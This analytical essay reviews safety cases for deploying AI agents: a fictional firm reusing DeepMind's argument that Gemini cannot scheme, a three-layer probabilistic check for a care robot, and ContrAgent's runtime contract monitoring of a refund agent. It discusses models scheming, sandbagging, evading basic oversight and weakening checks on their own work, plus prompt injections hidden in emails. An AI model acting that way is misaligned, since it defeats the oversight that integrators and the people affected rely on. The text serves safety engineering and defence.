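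The deploying organisation also had a part in the contract for DNV's ferry, but it promised something specific, a valid route and a safe distance. Good oversight is harder to specify because it depends on how people behave from day to day. RobotCorp can set up its software so that nobody can add the agent's code to a product without a second person's approval, and an engineer can check that setting in a minute. It is harder to check whether the second person understands the code, especially after a long day of approving the agent's work. The reviewers also expect people to check less carefully as they come to trust an AI system. The assumption of good oversight could therefore be true when RobotCorp installs the agent but false a year later, even if nobody has changed a setting.

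### A harm threshold a hundred times too high

RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from the agent's code below $10 million. DeepMind's guarantee covers only "severe harm", which the case doesn't define. The reviewers report that DeepMind elsewhere describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and leaves society to decide the threshold. The reviewers needed a measurable threshold, so they drew on New York's AI safety law and British government risk guidance to define severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

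On that reading, the two limits on losses differ by a factor of 100. The gap for physical harm is at least as wide, since even one death is unacceptable under RobotCorp's safety case. If a robot killed a factory worker, it would violate RobotCorp's requirement, but the harm would be far below DeepMind's threshold.

An accident at the American trading firm Knight Capital falls between the two limits. In 2012, the firm released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. The reviewers use this to show that great damage can get past ordinary oversight without any stealth, since nobody was trying to hide the fault. It is an awkward example of severe harm, because the loss was less than half of their own threshold. But it was 46 times RobotCorp's limit. (Their other main example, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed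 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, easily exceeds both.)

DeepMind's contract had a stronger assumption and a weaker guarantee than the one RobotCorp needed, which is the reverse of a refinement. Fixing either problem would have left the other. If RobotCorp's programmers had worked in Google's offices under Google's oversight, they would still have had no assurance against a $50 million accident.

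### Importing the objections

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. A finished case should answer every defeater, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind had openly listed several against its own argument, but the reviewers found neither an estimate of the risks they left nor a reason for accepting them. Among DeepMind's own doubts were these:

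- A model might write code that is too advanced for human reviewers to understand, and so need little stealth.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- People might oversee models less strictly than employees, particularly if models produce huge amounts of code.
- The test tasks might differ too much from real sabotage.

The reviewers added others. For instance, DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but a deployed agent also has instructions, tools and a memory of earlier tasks. These can supply the situational awareness that the model lacks. If somebody has pasted the review policy into the agent's prompt, the agent doesn't have to work out who checks its code. The guardrails had a similar problem, because their suppliers had tested them without retrieved passages.

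A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a highly skilled schemer on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it couldn't scheme in real use.

An integrator who imports a module also takes on its defeaters. The RobotCorp team recorded 18 defeaters against their own safety case, and 11 of them concerned the inability argument they had imported from DeepMind. They kept the argument as one of three lines of defence during the trial, but expected to delete it from the next version.

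### What the team did instead

The chief executive had wanted the agent for general use throughout the company. The team first limited it to the engineers who write the robots' product code. They excluded the safety team because an agent that helps build the safety systems could weaken the checks on its own work.

They then widened the system boundary to include the whole software development process, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots and their surroundings. This helps because harmful code has to get through several stages before it hurts anyone, and RobotCorp can act at each of them. The wider boundary also means that RobotCorp has to guarantee good oversight and support that guarantee with its own evidence, whereas in DeepMind's safety case good oversight was an assumption about the system's surroundings.

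The team withdrew the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because it had no number attached and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with the testable claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a stated share of deliberately harmful changes.

The base model stayed outside the boundary. Barrett and colleagues write that RobotCorp assures "the configured instance, and not the model", which is close to Graydon and Bate's distinction between component type and component instance. They define an instance by the version of the model, the software that turns it into an agent, and its permissions. The safety claim lasts for three months. If the model version, software or permissions change during that time, for example because Google replaces Gemini 2.5 with a newer version, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp revalidates it.

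The claim itself is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. The team divided this allowance among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Allowance | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

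The allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, but the team did not explain where that figure came from. They also split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm to the company's own systems, such as its finances. Their draft assigns the entire scheming allowance of 1 in 40,000 to the first, which leaves nothing for the second. They acknowledge that this division isn't finished.

Finally, the team put off the decision about installing the agent. They couldn't justify installing it, because nearly all the evidence for the new checks was still marked "to be gathered". Instead, they asked whether the head of product development should pay for building the checks and collecting the evidence. This is much easier to justify, since the company can stop the work at any time and nobody gets hurt in the meantime. Even so, the manager would need to compare the cost of the checks with the value of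 faster programming, which the team had not done.

### What a laboratory could supply

Barrett and colleagues recommend that laboratories publish component safety cases, written for customers who will build the model into something else. Each should include:

- **Safety application conditions.** These state what has to be true for the laboratory's claim to hold, and what the integrator must do to make it true.
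- **An analysis of failures and vulnerabilities.** The laboratory describes the known ways in which the model can fail, be attacked or scheme, and how likely they are. RobotCorp's team had to work these out for themselves and missed some. Only when they compared their case with British guidance on disloyal employees did they notice that the agent might manipulate staff, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.
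- **Calibration data.** The laboratory publishes its capability tests in a form that tells integrators how skilled an opponent their safeguards must withstand, and names the exact configuration it tested.

Other industries already do much of this. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, suppliers provide a safety manual with each component. The phrase "safety application conditions" comes from EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. Automotive suppliers publish assumptions of use for their "safety elements out of context".

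A laboratory could replace a vague assumption about the integrator with a condition the integrator can test. For example, its claim about a coding agent could depend on the integrator catching at least 95% of harmful changes. RobotCorp could then ask its engineers to plant faults in the code and count how many its checks find. As with the sample of 59 system prompts, finding all 59 of 59 planted faults would be fair evidence that the company meets the condition.

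The test's value would still depend on the quality of the planted faults. If the agent can hide faults better than RobotCorp's engineers can, a perfect score on the engineers' faults is little evidence that the agent's faults would be caught. The company would need the calibration data to know how well to hide the faults, and the failure analysis to know where to plant them.

Some of this information would also help attackers. The reviewers accept that laboratories may need to keep sensitive details from the public, and suggest giving trusted reviewers controlled access to them. That works for a handful of auditors, but it is harder to see how it would work for the huge number of businesses that build products on these models.

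### How much one trial can show

DeepMind didn't write its safety case for customers, so it's unsurprising that a customer couldn't use it. The reviewers weren't sure whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. They call it unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and they found so many gaps partly because DeepMind had set out its reasoning clearly.

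Laboratories generally write such arguments about their own use of a model. The worked example in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also concerns an agent inside an AI company, with access to the company's code and internal messages. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, the "appropriate governance function" reads the safety case and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance board at Google can find out how Google oversees its models by asking, but RobotCorp can't, so it needs that information in writing.

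The trial is weak evidence that component safety cases would work. RobotCorp is fictional, its safeguards exist only on paper, and the team never had a component safety case to try out. The trial also doesn't independently confirm the review, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. It does show fairly convincingly that this particular case couldn't be reused, because anyone can see the mismatches in location and scale by reading the claim. A real company trying to argue that its coding agent was safe would face the same gap as RobotCorp between what the laboratory had shown and what the company needed.

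The more serious objection is that inability arguments may not last. The reviewers note that DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. Customers want agents that can work by themselves, so developers are trying to make their models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. The same skills make scheming easier. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. They cite a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which they saw both stealth and situational awareness.

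Google DeepMind's framework defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out, without further safeguards, that a model would significantly undermine human control. Above that level, DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and the defences around it as well as its abilities. The definition of stealth still depends on the model's surroundings, because it means the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms". A customer with less than basic oversight could have a problem before the model reaches DeepMind's threshold.

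A laboratory could instead argue that a model is safe because its goals are good. This argument would suit customers because the goals come with the model wherever it is deployed, but Barrett and colleagues knew of no component safety case of this kind. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk includes one part of such an argument, a claim that the model lacks consistent dangerous goals, alongside claims that the model is weak at complex deception and a discussion of monitoring.

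That leaves control arguments, which a laboratory can't complete alone because the customer provides much of the control. But the three items that Barrett and colleagues ask for don't depend on the model being incapable of scheming. An integrator would need them even more for a model that could scheme, because safety would then depend mostly on the integrator's own safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the leading developers did not offer component safety cases. The laboratories continue to publish long safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), released in October, covers the model's training, the safeguards that operate while it runs, the monitoring of user accounts and the company's assessment of the model against its own framework. RobotCorp would have to work out which of those protections come with the model and which depend on DeepMind's own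 work.

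## A care robot's plans checked in three stages

RobotCorp's team split their allowance for harm among several causes, so that the parts added up to the whole. Adding failure rates is safe, but it can exaggerate the risk because it counts an event twice if two things go wrong at once. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues try to improve on this method in their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026). They propose surrounding any AI agent built on a language model with three layers of checks, each relying on the guarantee of the one before.

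Their example is a service robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and drinking enough, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers:

| Layer | Information it uses | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
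| User | The request, the home's policies and the caregiver's role | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only authorised rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | The same, plus sensor data about the home | The user layer's guarantee | The robot stays in certified conditions and under a speed limit |
| Functional | The same, plus the robot's movements from moment to moment | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions; contact forces stay below a limit; any violation triggers a correction or a safe stop |

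### Three rooms

The user layer checks the plan before the robot has observed anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or goes through a bathroom with the cameras on. It also turns the home's policies into limits on speed and force and a list of forbidden areas. The other layers can tighten these limits but not loosen them, because the lowest speed limit always applies and an area that any layer forbids stays forbidden.

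If the plan passes, the operational layer compares the sensor data with the robot's operational design domain, which here covers who may enter a room as well as conditions such as lighting and obstacles. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer removes that visit from the plan and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but within the domain if the robot drives slowly, so that visit goes ahead with a speed limit.

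The functional layer runs while the robot moves. It makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor. In Room 12 it uses a control barrier function to limit the arm's force during the handover. This function is a mathematical rule that changes each motor command only as much as needed to keep the robot within safe limits. In Room 18 moved furniture is blocking the spot where the robot was going to deliver the water. The functional layer sends an updated obstacle map back to the operational layer, and if the robot can't finish safely, the user layer can request a new plan or alert the caregiver.

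Some of these assumptions are easy to check. A login shows whether the caregiver is authorised, and a program can read the robot's speed. "No policy or ethical violations" is much vaguer, and Bensalem and colleagues say that turning informal policies into something a program can check is an open problem.

The operational layer also assumes more than it needs. If the plan omits the water, the user layer has not met its guarantee, so on a strict reading the operational layer no longer guarantees anything, even though the missing water doesn't affect whether the corridor is bright enough. A narrower assumption, such as a list of permitted rooms, would be easier to check and would fail less often.

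None of the layers checks whether the robot correctly judges that a resident is dehydrated. The robot can still leave someone without water even when its plan is right, conditions are normal and its movements are gentle. The resident of Room 15 depends on the caregiver reading the notification and having time to visit, but none of the three contracts includes this assumption about staffing.

### What a probabilistic contract promises

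Nobody can promise that a language model will never write a bad plan, so each guarantee comes with a probability. The theory behind this predates language models. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* defines a probabilistic contract as an ordinary contract, a list of the inputs that vary at random, and a probability distribution for them. A component satisfies the contract at level β if, with probability at least β, it meets the guarantee whatever values its other inputs take.

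The distribution is part of the contract rather than the component, so an integrator can give it to a supplier and ask for a component that works in 90% of runs under those conditions. For the care robot, the distribution would have to describe caregivers' requests, residents' habits and how often someone moves the furniture, which at least puts the assumption about the population in writing.

If one component satisfies its contract at level 0.95 and another at 0.90, the theory guarantees that together they reach at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. This holds only if their random inputs are separate and independent, and neither component controls a random input of the other. The care robot breaks the second condition because the user layer produces the plan that the operational layer receives. One solution is to assign no probabilities to the plan and require the operational layer to handle any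 plan the user layer might pass on.

*Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability, and shows that engineers can use standard verification methods to check whether a system satisfies such a contract and whether one contract refines another. Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* presents a theory, first published in 2024, in which time and physical quantities can vary continuously, as they do for a moving vehicle. Its example is automatic emergency braking. A typical requirement, from their earlier *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05.

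The probabilities needed to apply this to the care robot are hard to get. Engineers can often estimate failure rates for hardware, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate them for a language model agent, so the rates have to come from observed runs.

### From three rates to one

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the shares of rounds in which the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. A round is safe only if all three do. In the worst case the failures never overlap, which gives

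P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

The paper's Appendix C uses 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of rounds. If no two layers fail in the same round, 23% of rounds go wrong and 77% are safe. In the best case, the other two layers fail only in rounds where the operational layer also fails, and 90% are safe. The separate rates can't narrow the range between 77% and 90%.

An integrator who knows how the layers perform one after another can use the chain rule:

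P(safe) = p_U × p(O given U) × p(F given O and U) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

Out of 1,000 rounds, the user layer meets its guarantee in 950. The operational layer also meets its guarantee in 893 of those, and the functional layer in 857 of those 893. All three guarantees therefore hold in exactly 85.7% of rounds, whether or not the failures are independent. Multiplying the three layers' separate rates, which assumes independence, gives 78.7%.

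The chain-rule figure is seven points higher because Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer removes many plans that would have caused problems later. They say this may or may not happen in a real deployment.

The paper also describes all its numbers as illustrative, and an integrator shouldn't reuse them. The 90% for the operational layer is based on a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their domain, or 70.72% when the requests were disguised. The paper assumes that a purpose-built checker would miss somewhat fewer than 12.24%. But that rate covers only out-of-domain requests, not all rounds. If one round in ten leaves the domain and the checker misses 12% of those, the layer fails in only 1.2% of rounds. The formulas make sense only if all three rates are shares of the same set of rounds.

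Strengthening one layer can make up for a small gap in another, although Bensalem and colleagues claim it cannot. If p_O falls from 0.90 to 0.85, raising p_F from 0.92 to 0.97 brings the result of the first formula back to exactly 77%. Their claim does hold for large gaps. If p_O falls to 0.75, no more than 75% of rounds can be safe, however good the other layers are.

### A bound that counts the worst rounds as safe

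The paper has another formula, called B2, for an integrator who also knows how often each pair of layers fails together. The worst-case formula subtracts a round twice if two layers fail in it, so B2 adds the pairs back:

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(U and O fail) + P(U and F fail) + P(O and F fail).

In Appendix C, Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair fails together in 2% of rounds, which gives 0.77 + 0.06 = 83%. As printed, the calculation doesn't rule out a lower true figure, although they present 83% as a lower bound on safety.

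Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of rounds and never fail otherwise. Then 90% of rounds are safe. Each layer works 90% of the time, so the worst-case formula gives 70%. Each of the three pairs of layers also fails together in 10% of rounds, so B2 adds 30 points and gives 100%.

To see what went wrong, count how many times each formula subtracts a failed round:

| Layers that fail in the round | No pairs added back | All three pairs added back | Two pairs added back |
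|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A lower bound on safety has to subtract every failed round at least once. B2 never subtracts the rounds in which everything fails, so it counts them as safe and is too high by exactly the share of such rounds.

The paper's own figures show this. Appendix C assumes that all three layers fail together in 0.4% of rounds and calculates an exact safety of 82.6%, 0.4 percentage points below the supposed lower bound of 83.0%.

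B2 is a valid *upper* bound. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, list the same inequality, due to Bonferroni, as a lower bound on the probability that at least one thing goes wrong, so it gives an upper bound on the probability that nothing goes wrong.

The fix is to add back the joint failure rates of only two of the three pairs, preferably the two with the highest rates. In the example with 10% joint failures, this gives 70% + 20% = 90%, which is exactly right. With the figures from Appendix C, it gives 77% + 4% = 81%, safely below 82.6%.

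*A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) gives the general rule for any number of events. The pairs must form a tree, linking all the events without a loop. Three layers linked by three pairs form a loop, so one pair must be left out. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits this bound to Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982.

An integrator who knows only the sum of the pair rates can use Kwerel's bound, which adds back two thirds of that sum. With equal pair rates, this again gives 81%. If the pairs failed together in 4%, 1% and 1% of rounds, Hunter's rule would give 82% and Kwerel's bound 81%.

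Pair rates help more when many events overlap. Patil and Tanaka estimated the chance that a robot would hit an obstacle at some step along its route. Over 100 simulated routes, adding up the separate probabilities gave an average error of about 41 percentage points, while Hunter's bound gave about 9. The care robot has three layers and modest overlaps, so using pair rates gains it only four points.

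### Can any condition rescue B2?

B2 would be exact if the three layers could never all fail in the same round. Appendix A of the paper, which gives the bounds in more detail, repeats the formula without this condition or any other that would make it correct.

Appendix C gives a condition, that each pair of layers fails together in no more than 7.7% of rounds. But B2 reaches 100% at 7.7%, so the condition only keeps B2 from exceeding 100%. The paper's example, at 2%, meets the condition and still gives a figure that is too high. The pair rates couldn't all reach 7.7%, since the user layer fails in only 5% of rounds. If each pair failed together in 5% of rounds, the other two layers would fail whenever the user layer did. The true safety would then be 87%, but B2 would give 92%.

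The paper also calls both 82.6% and 85.7% exact, although they are supposed to describe the same robot. Both formulas are correct, but their inputs don't match. In the chain-rule example, the operational layer keeps its guarantee in 900 of 1,000 rounds, and the user layer also keeps its guarantee in 893 of those. So of the user layer's 50 failures, 7 happen when the operational layer keeps its guarantee and 43 happen when it fails too. Both layers therefore fail in 4.3% of rounds, not the 2% assumed in the other calculation. An integrator who measured all the rates on the same rounds would get the same answer from both formulas.

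### When the layers share a language model

The 0.4-point error hardly matters in this made-up example, but it equals the rate at which all three layers fail together, which could be much higher if the layers share a language model. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a single hallucination or malicious prompt may defeat every layer that uses the same model. B2 is therefore likely to be furthest off when the layers share a model, which is also when an integrator has most reason to measure joint failures.

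The paper does warn against relying on B2, but for a different reason. It states that more joint failures raise both B2 and the true risk. But if the separate failure rates stay the same, the true risk falls. In the example where all three layers fail together, 10% of rounds are unsafe, compared with 30% if the same failures never overlapped.

When the care robot's layers fail together, fewer rounds may be unsafe than if the same failures were spread out, because the layers check different things and a round is unsafe if any one of them fails. Joint failures made the insurer's chatbot less safe, because a harmful answer got out only if both the guardrail and the model failed. A shared model can still do harm in the care robot, for instance by raising the layers' separate failure rates, and a round in which every layer fails is probably worse than one with a single lapse.

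Bensalem and colleagues suggest separating the layers either by basing the motion limits on a physical model of the robot that shares nothing with the language model, or by using a different language model in each layer. The second option helps less, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer handles the same plan.

### Are three layers the minimum?

The paper's boldest claim is that no agent can be adequately checked with fewer than three layers. The argument rests on when information becomes available:

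1. Someone must establish that a plan is authorised before the robot acts, because actions in the physical world are often irreversible.
2. Whether conditions are suitable depends on the real state of the home, which nobody knows until the sensors have measured it.
3. Whether the motion is safe depends on the robot's path, which doesn't exist until the robot moves.

Bensalem and colleagues then consider the three ways of merging two layers. Merging the user and operational layers means either judging the home before seeing it or approving the plan too late. Merging the operational and functional layers leaves the motion controller without a fixed verdict to rely on. Merging the user and functional layers puts two checks in one component, but they still happen at different times. They conclude that any design with fewer than three layers either breaks one of the requirements or implicitly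 contains the three stages.

That last escape clause weakens the claim considerably, because a single program that checks the plan, then the home, then the motion would still count as three layers with hidden boundaries. That leaves only the claim that the checks have to happen at different times, which few engineers would dispute.

Three separate stages may not be needed. A robot can read its sensors while it is parked, so one check could cover the request, the policies and the state of the home before the robot moves. This would respect the reason for the first requirement, which is that actions are irreversible. It would break the requirement only because the paper's version also bars the check from using any observation of the world, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Some policies need such an observation. For example, a resident may be asleep outside the official rest hours,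 and only a sensor or a person can find that out.

The boundary between the operational and functional layers is also less firm than the proof needs. The proof requires a final verdict on the conditions before the robot moves, but in Room 18 the operational layer revises its constraints in the middle of the round, and in Appendix A it checks both before and during execution.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that the chain rule is usable only with three separate layers, because otherwise nobody can estimate its factors independently. But even if a single program made every decision, an evaluator could estimate each factor by recording 1,000 rounds, marking which guarantees held in each, and counting. A good reason to build separate layers is that they would make it easier to find the cause of a failure and to give different companies responsibility for different parts.

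The paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites a 2024 benchmark of 16 agents, none of which scored above 60% for safety. They did much worse on behaviour (30.4%) than on content (68.4%). The paper says this is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The agents tested are also long out of date.

### Replies to other views

Some researchers would rather train safe behaviour into the model than build checks around it. Bensalem and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, using learning for perception and contracts for certification. They think training alone is unlikely to satisfy a certifier, but leave the question open.

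The paper accepts that yes-or-no guarantees are better than probabilities wherever engineers can get them, but it considers such a guarantee impossible for the whole system because the language model's output, the sensors and the surroundings all vary. The operational layer must still give the same yes-or-no verdict whenever it receives the same estimate of the home, so that an auditor can reproduce the result. That verdict can be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

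Running three checks in a row also takes time. The paper therefore limits its proposal to agents that plan far enough ahead for the checks to finish, and suggests running some of them in parallel. It doesn't measure the delay.

For a care home, the hardest objection is that a robot can be perfectly safe by blocking every plan. The paper concedes that its contracts contain nothing about usefulness, and cites VeriGuard, a system that nearly eliminated successful attacks while completing almost as many tasks. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't help the residents of Rooms 12 and 18 if their robot stays in its dock. The home would have to add a guarantee about completed visits and measure it alongside the safety rates.

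### Keeping the rates up to date

When the supplier replaces the language model, the contracts keep their form but their probabilities no longer apply, so the integrator has to estimate them again from new runs. Estimating a safety rate of about 86% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,200 independent rounds. At ten rounds a day, this would take four months, and the supplier may well change the model again in that time.

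The integrator has to recheck the functional layer even if the motion controller hasn't changed, because the layer's rate, p(F given O and U), depends on the plans that reach it, and a new model may write different plans. Small errors in the estimated rates also matter. If p(O given U) is 0.90 rather than 0.94, the chain-rule figure falls from 85.7% to 82.1%.

The rounds may not be independent either. Bensalem and colleagues attribute this partly to each step in a run depending on the steps before it. They also note that a language model can give different answers to the same instruction, which is a weaker reason because random results can still be independent, as dice throws are. Separate rounds can be linked as well. If a sofa blocks the way in Room 18 for a month, we learn much less from 300 rounds in that month than from 300 rounds in different homes.

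They list several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but none that also handles several layers with a shared model. Combining the estimates increases the uncertainty. If the integrator knows each of the three rates to within one point, the worst-case formula could be off by three points. If each estimate has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are right may be as low as 85%.

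The layers also assume that instructions come from one person. Suppose a scheduling agent tells the care robot that the procedure in Room 15 has finished. The user layer has no guarantee about messages from other agents, which might be mistaken or malicious. Bensalem and colleagues propose a further layer that would trace each instruction to a verified person, and consider it the most important extension once the single-agent problems are solved.

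### Letting a guarantee weaken gradually

Bensalem and colleagues would like to replace the usual all-or-nothing contract with a robust contract, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. The integrator could then keep the system running in a limited way until someone recertifies it.

This is fairly straightforward for physical quantities. Suppose the functional layer assumes a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second, and the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it stops within 25 centimetres. At 0.55 metres per second, 10% over the assumed limit, it needs just over 30 centimetres, so the engineer can still guarantee a stop within 31. Some violations would remain absolute, such as entering a room where the robot isn't certified to work.

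The user layer would need a similar measure for instructions and plans, so that the integrator could tell how far a plan is from an acceptable one, but none exists. Counting changed words doesn't work. Deleting "not" from "do not disturb residents during rest periods" changes one word and reverses the instruction, while rewording it as "let everyone sleep undisturbed in their rest hours" changes most of the words and keeps the meaning. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates a certain number of altered words, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether two plans mean the same thing.

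## A customer-service agent checked against a contract while it runs

Engineers have no good measure of how far a care robot's plan is from an acceptable one. A shop's refund agent is easier to check, because money leaves the shop only when the agent calls a payment tool, and a program can read each call before the tool runs.

Xiao and colleagues built such a program, called ContrAgent, which can check their refund contract. The contract assumes valid authorization from a policy service (a program that looks up what the shop allows) and guarantees that refunds stay within the limit.

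ContrAgent checks the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions. It applies yes-or-no tests to each action, such as whether the tool is "refund", whether the amount is at most $42, or whether the tool's reply matches a pattern. These tests don't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Some tests depend on what the agent does, and others on its surroundings, such as tool replies, customers' messages and permissions. The contract's assumption may use only tests of the surroundings.

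### Rules about order

A test of one call can't express the rule that approval must come before a refund. For this, Xiao and colleagues use linear temporal logic over finite traces, which adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: p holds at the agent's next action.
- F p: p holds now or at some later action.
- G p: p holds at every action from now on.
- p U q: p holds until q does, and q does eventually hold.

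The guarantee in their example is then roughly

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

The agent issues no refund until there is an approval, and no refund exceeds $42. Read strictly, the first half also requires every session to contain an approval, so the agent would breach it if a customer only asked about opening hours. Adding "or there is never a refund" to the first half fixes this, as the paper does for a similar rule in an appendix.

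Because sessions are finite, we can tell whether the agent has broken a promise to do something later. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, written G(refund → F confirmation). The promise isn't broken while the session is open, because the agent can still send the confirmation, but it is broken if the session ends without one.

Each formula corresponds to a small machine that reads one action at a time. For the approval rule, the machine starts in the state "no approval yet". An approval moves it to "approved", a refund before approval moves it to "broken", and both of these states are permanent. In one set of tests, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, checking a call typically took about a tenth of a millisecond.

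### One refund, three outcomes

The paper's own worked run sets the assumption to "true", so only the guarantee can fail. Suppose instead that the contract assumes every reply from the policy service is a decision in an agreed format. A customer wants $50 back for a damaged kettle, and the agent asks the policy service for approval. The run could continue in three ways:

| What happens | State of the contract | Where the integrator should look |
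|---|---|---|
| The service approves, and the agent proposes $40 | Still open | Nowhere |
| The service approves, and the agent proposes $50 | Guarantee violated | The agent |
| The service returns an error page | Assumption failed | The policy service |

After the $40 refund, the contract stays open because the agent could still break it later in the session. ContrAgent blocks the $50 refund before the payment tool runs, deletes the attempt from the trace and tells the agent which contract it would have broken. The agent can then propose $42.

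The error page violates the contract's assumption, so the agent's guarantee no longer applies and the agent could refund $500 without breaching the contract. ContrAgent therefore also steps in when an assumption fails, and can withhold the faulty reply from the agent. It cannot undo anything the policy service did while producing that reply.

Without separate verdicts, the shop would know only that a refund had gone wrong, and the agent's supplier and the operator of the policy service could blame each other. ContrAgent's report also identifies the contract and the action involved.

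That report is a starting point for an investigation, since the agent may have caused the error page by sending a garbled request. The service may also return a well-formed approval for the wrong customer, in which case the assumption holds as written and ContrAgent reports nothing. To catch this, the shop would have to compare the replies with its own records or write a more detailed assumption. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a contract that explicitly states the caller's authority, the session state and the sources of evidence the agent needs. Frequently changed limits go in a separate file with its own version number, so the shop could raise a limit from $42 to $60 without rewriting the contract.

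If the shop only replays old traces, the final verdict can also attribute the failure to the wrong party. Suppose the agent refunded $50 at its third action, and the policy service returned an error page at the eighth. After the third action, the contract's state is "guarantee violated". But under the definition that Xiao and colleagues use, a finished trace counts as "assumption failed" if the assumption fails at any point, whatever the agent did earlier. The final verdict would therefore attribute the failure only to the policy service. A live monitor would have blocked the refund at the third action. In a replay, the integrator should keep the first failure as well as the final verdict.

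### What the monitor caught

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on 280 customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The shop's equivalent of a policy permitted some tasks and forbade others. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
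|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The two safeguards that relied on a language model blocked many legitimate requests. Putting the rules in the prompt worked worst for long policies. With ten or more rules, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. An agent with a weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks (68% with ContrAgent), but ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, compared with 45% when the rules were in the prompt. An integrator who changes the model may therefore be able to keep this part of the safety case, which wasn't possible with the care robot's measured rates.

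When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, however, the same contracts caught only 75.1%, rather than 98%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught 54.7% of 95 runs. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover, since correcting the most influential test raised the overall rate only to 75.4%. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

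A second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other material that agents read. In replays of runs by 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the recorded attacks cut it to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks, so the 1.7% figure is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones.

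Counting violations can also make an agent look worse than it is. On a third benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the setting, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. In nearly all its successful runs, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule is left out of the count, it had a clean record in all four attempts on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three settings. Whether these violations matter for safety depends on which rules a shop cares about.

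None of these experiments counts failed assumptions separately, so the feature that should help most in assigning fault is still untested.

ContrAgent also can't judge meaning. It can search a reply for a banned phrase, but it can't recognize a rude tone, harmful advice in harmless words, or a customer's intention to cheat. Of the AgentDojo attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some only made the agent write what the attacker wanted in its reply. Xiao and colleagues say that such harms need a separate check of the content.

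### A contract around each model call

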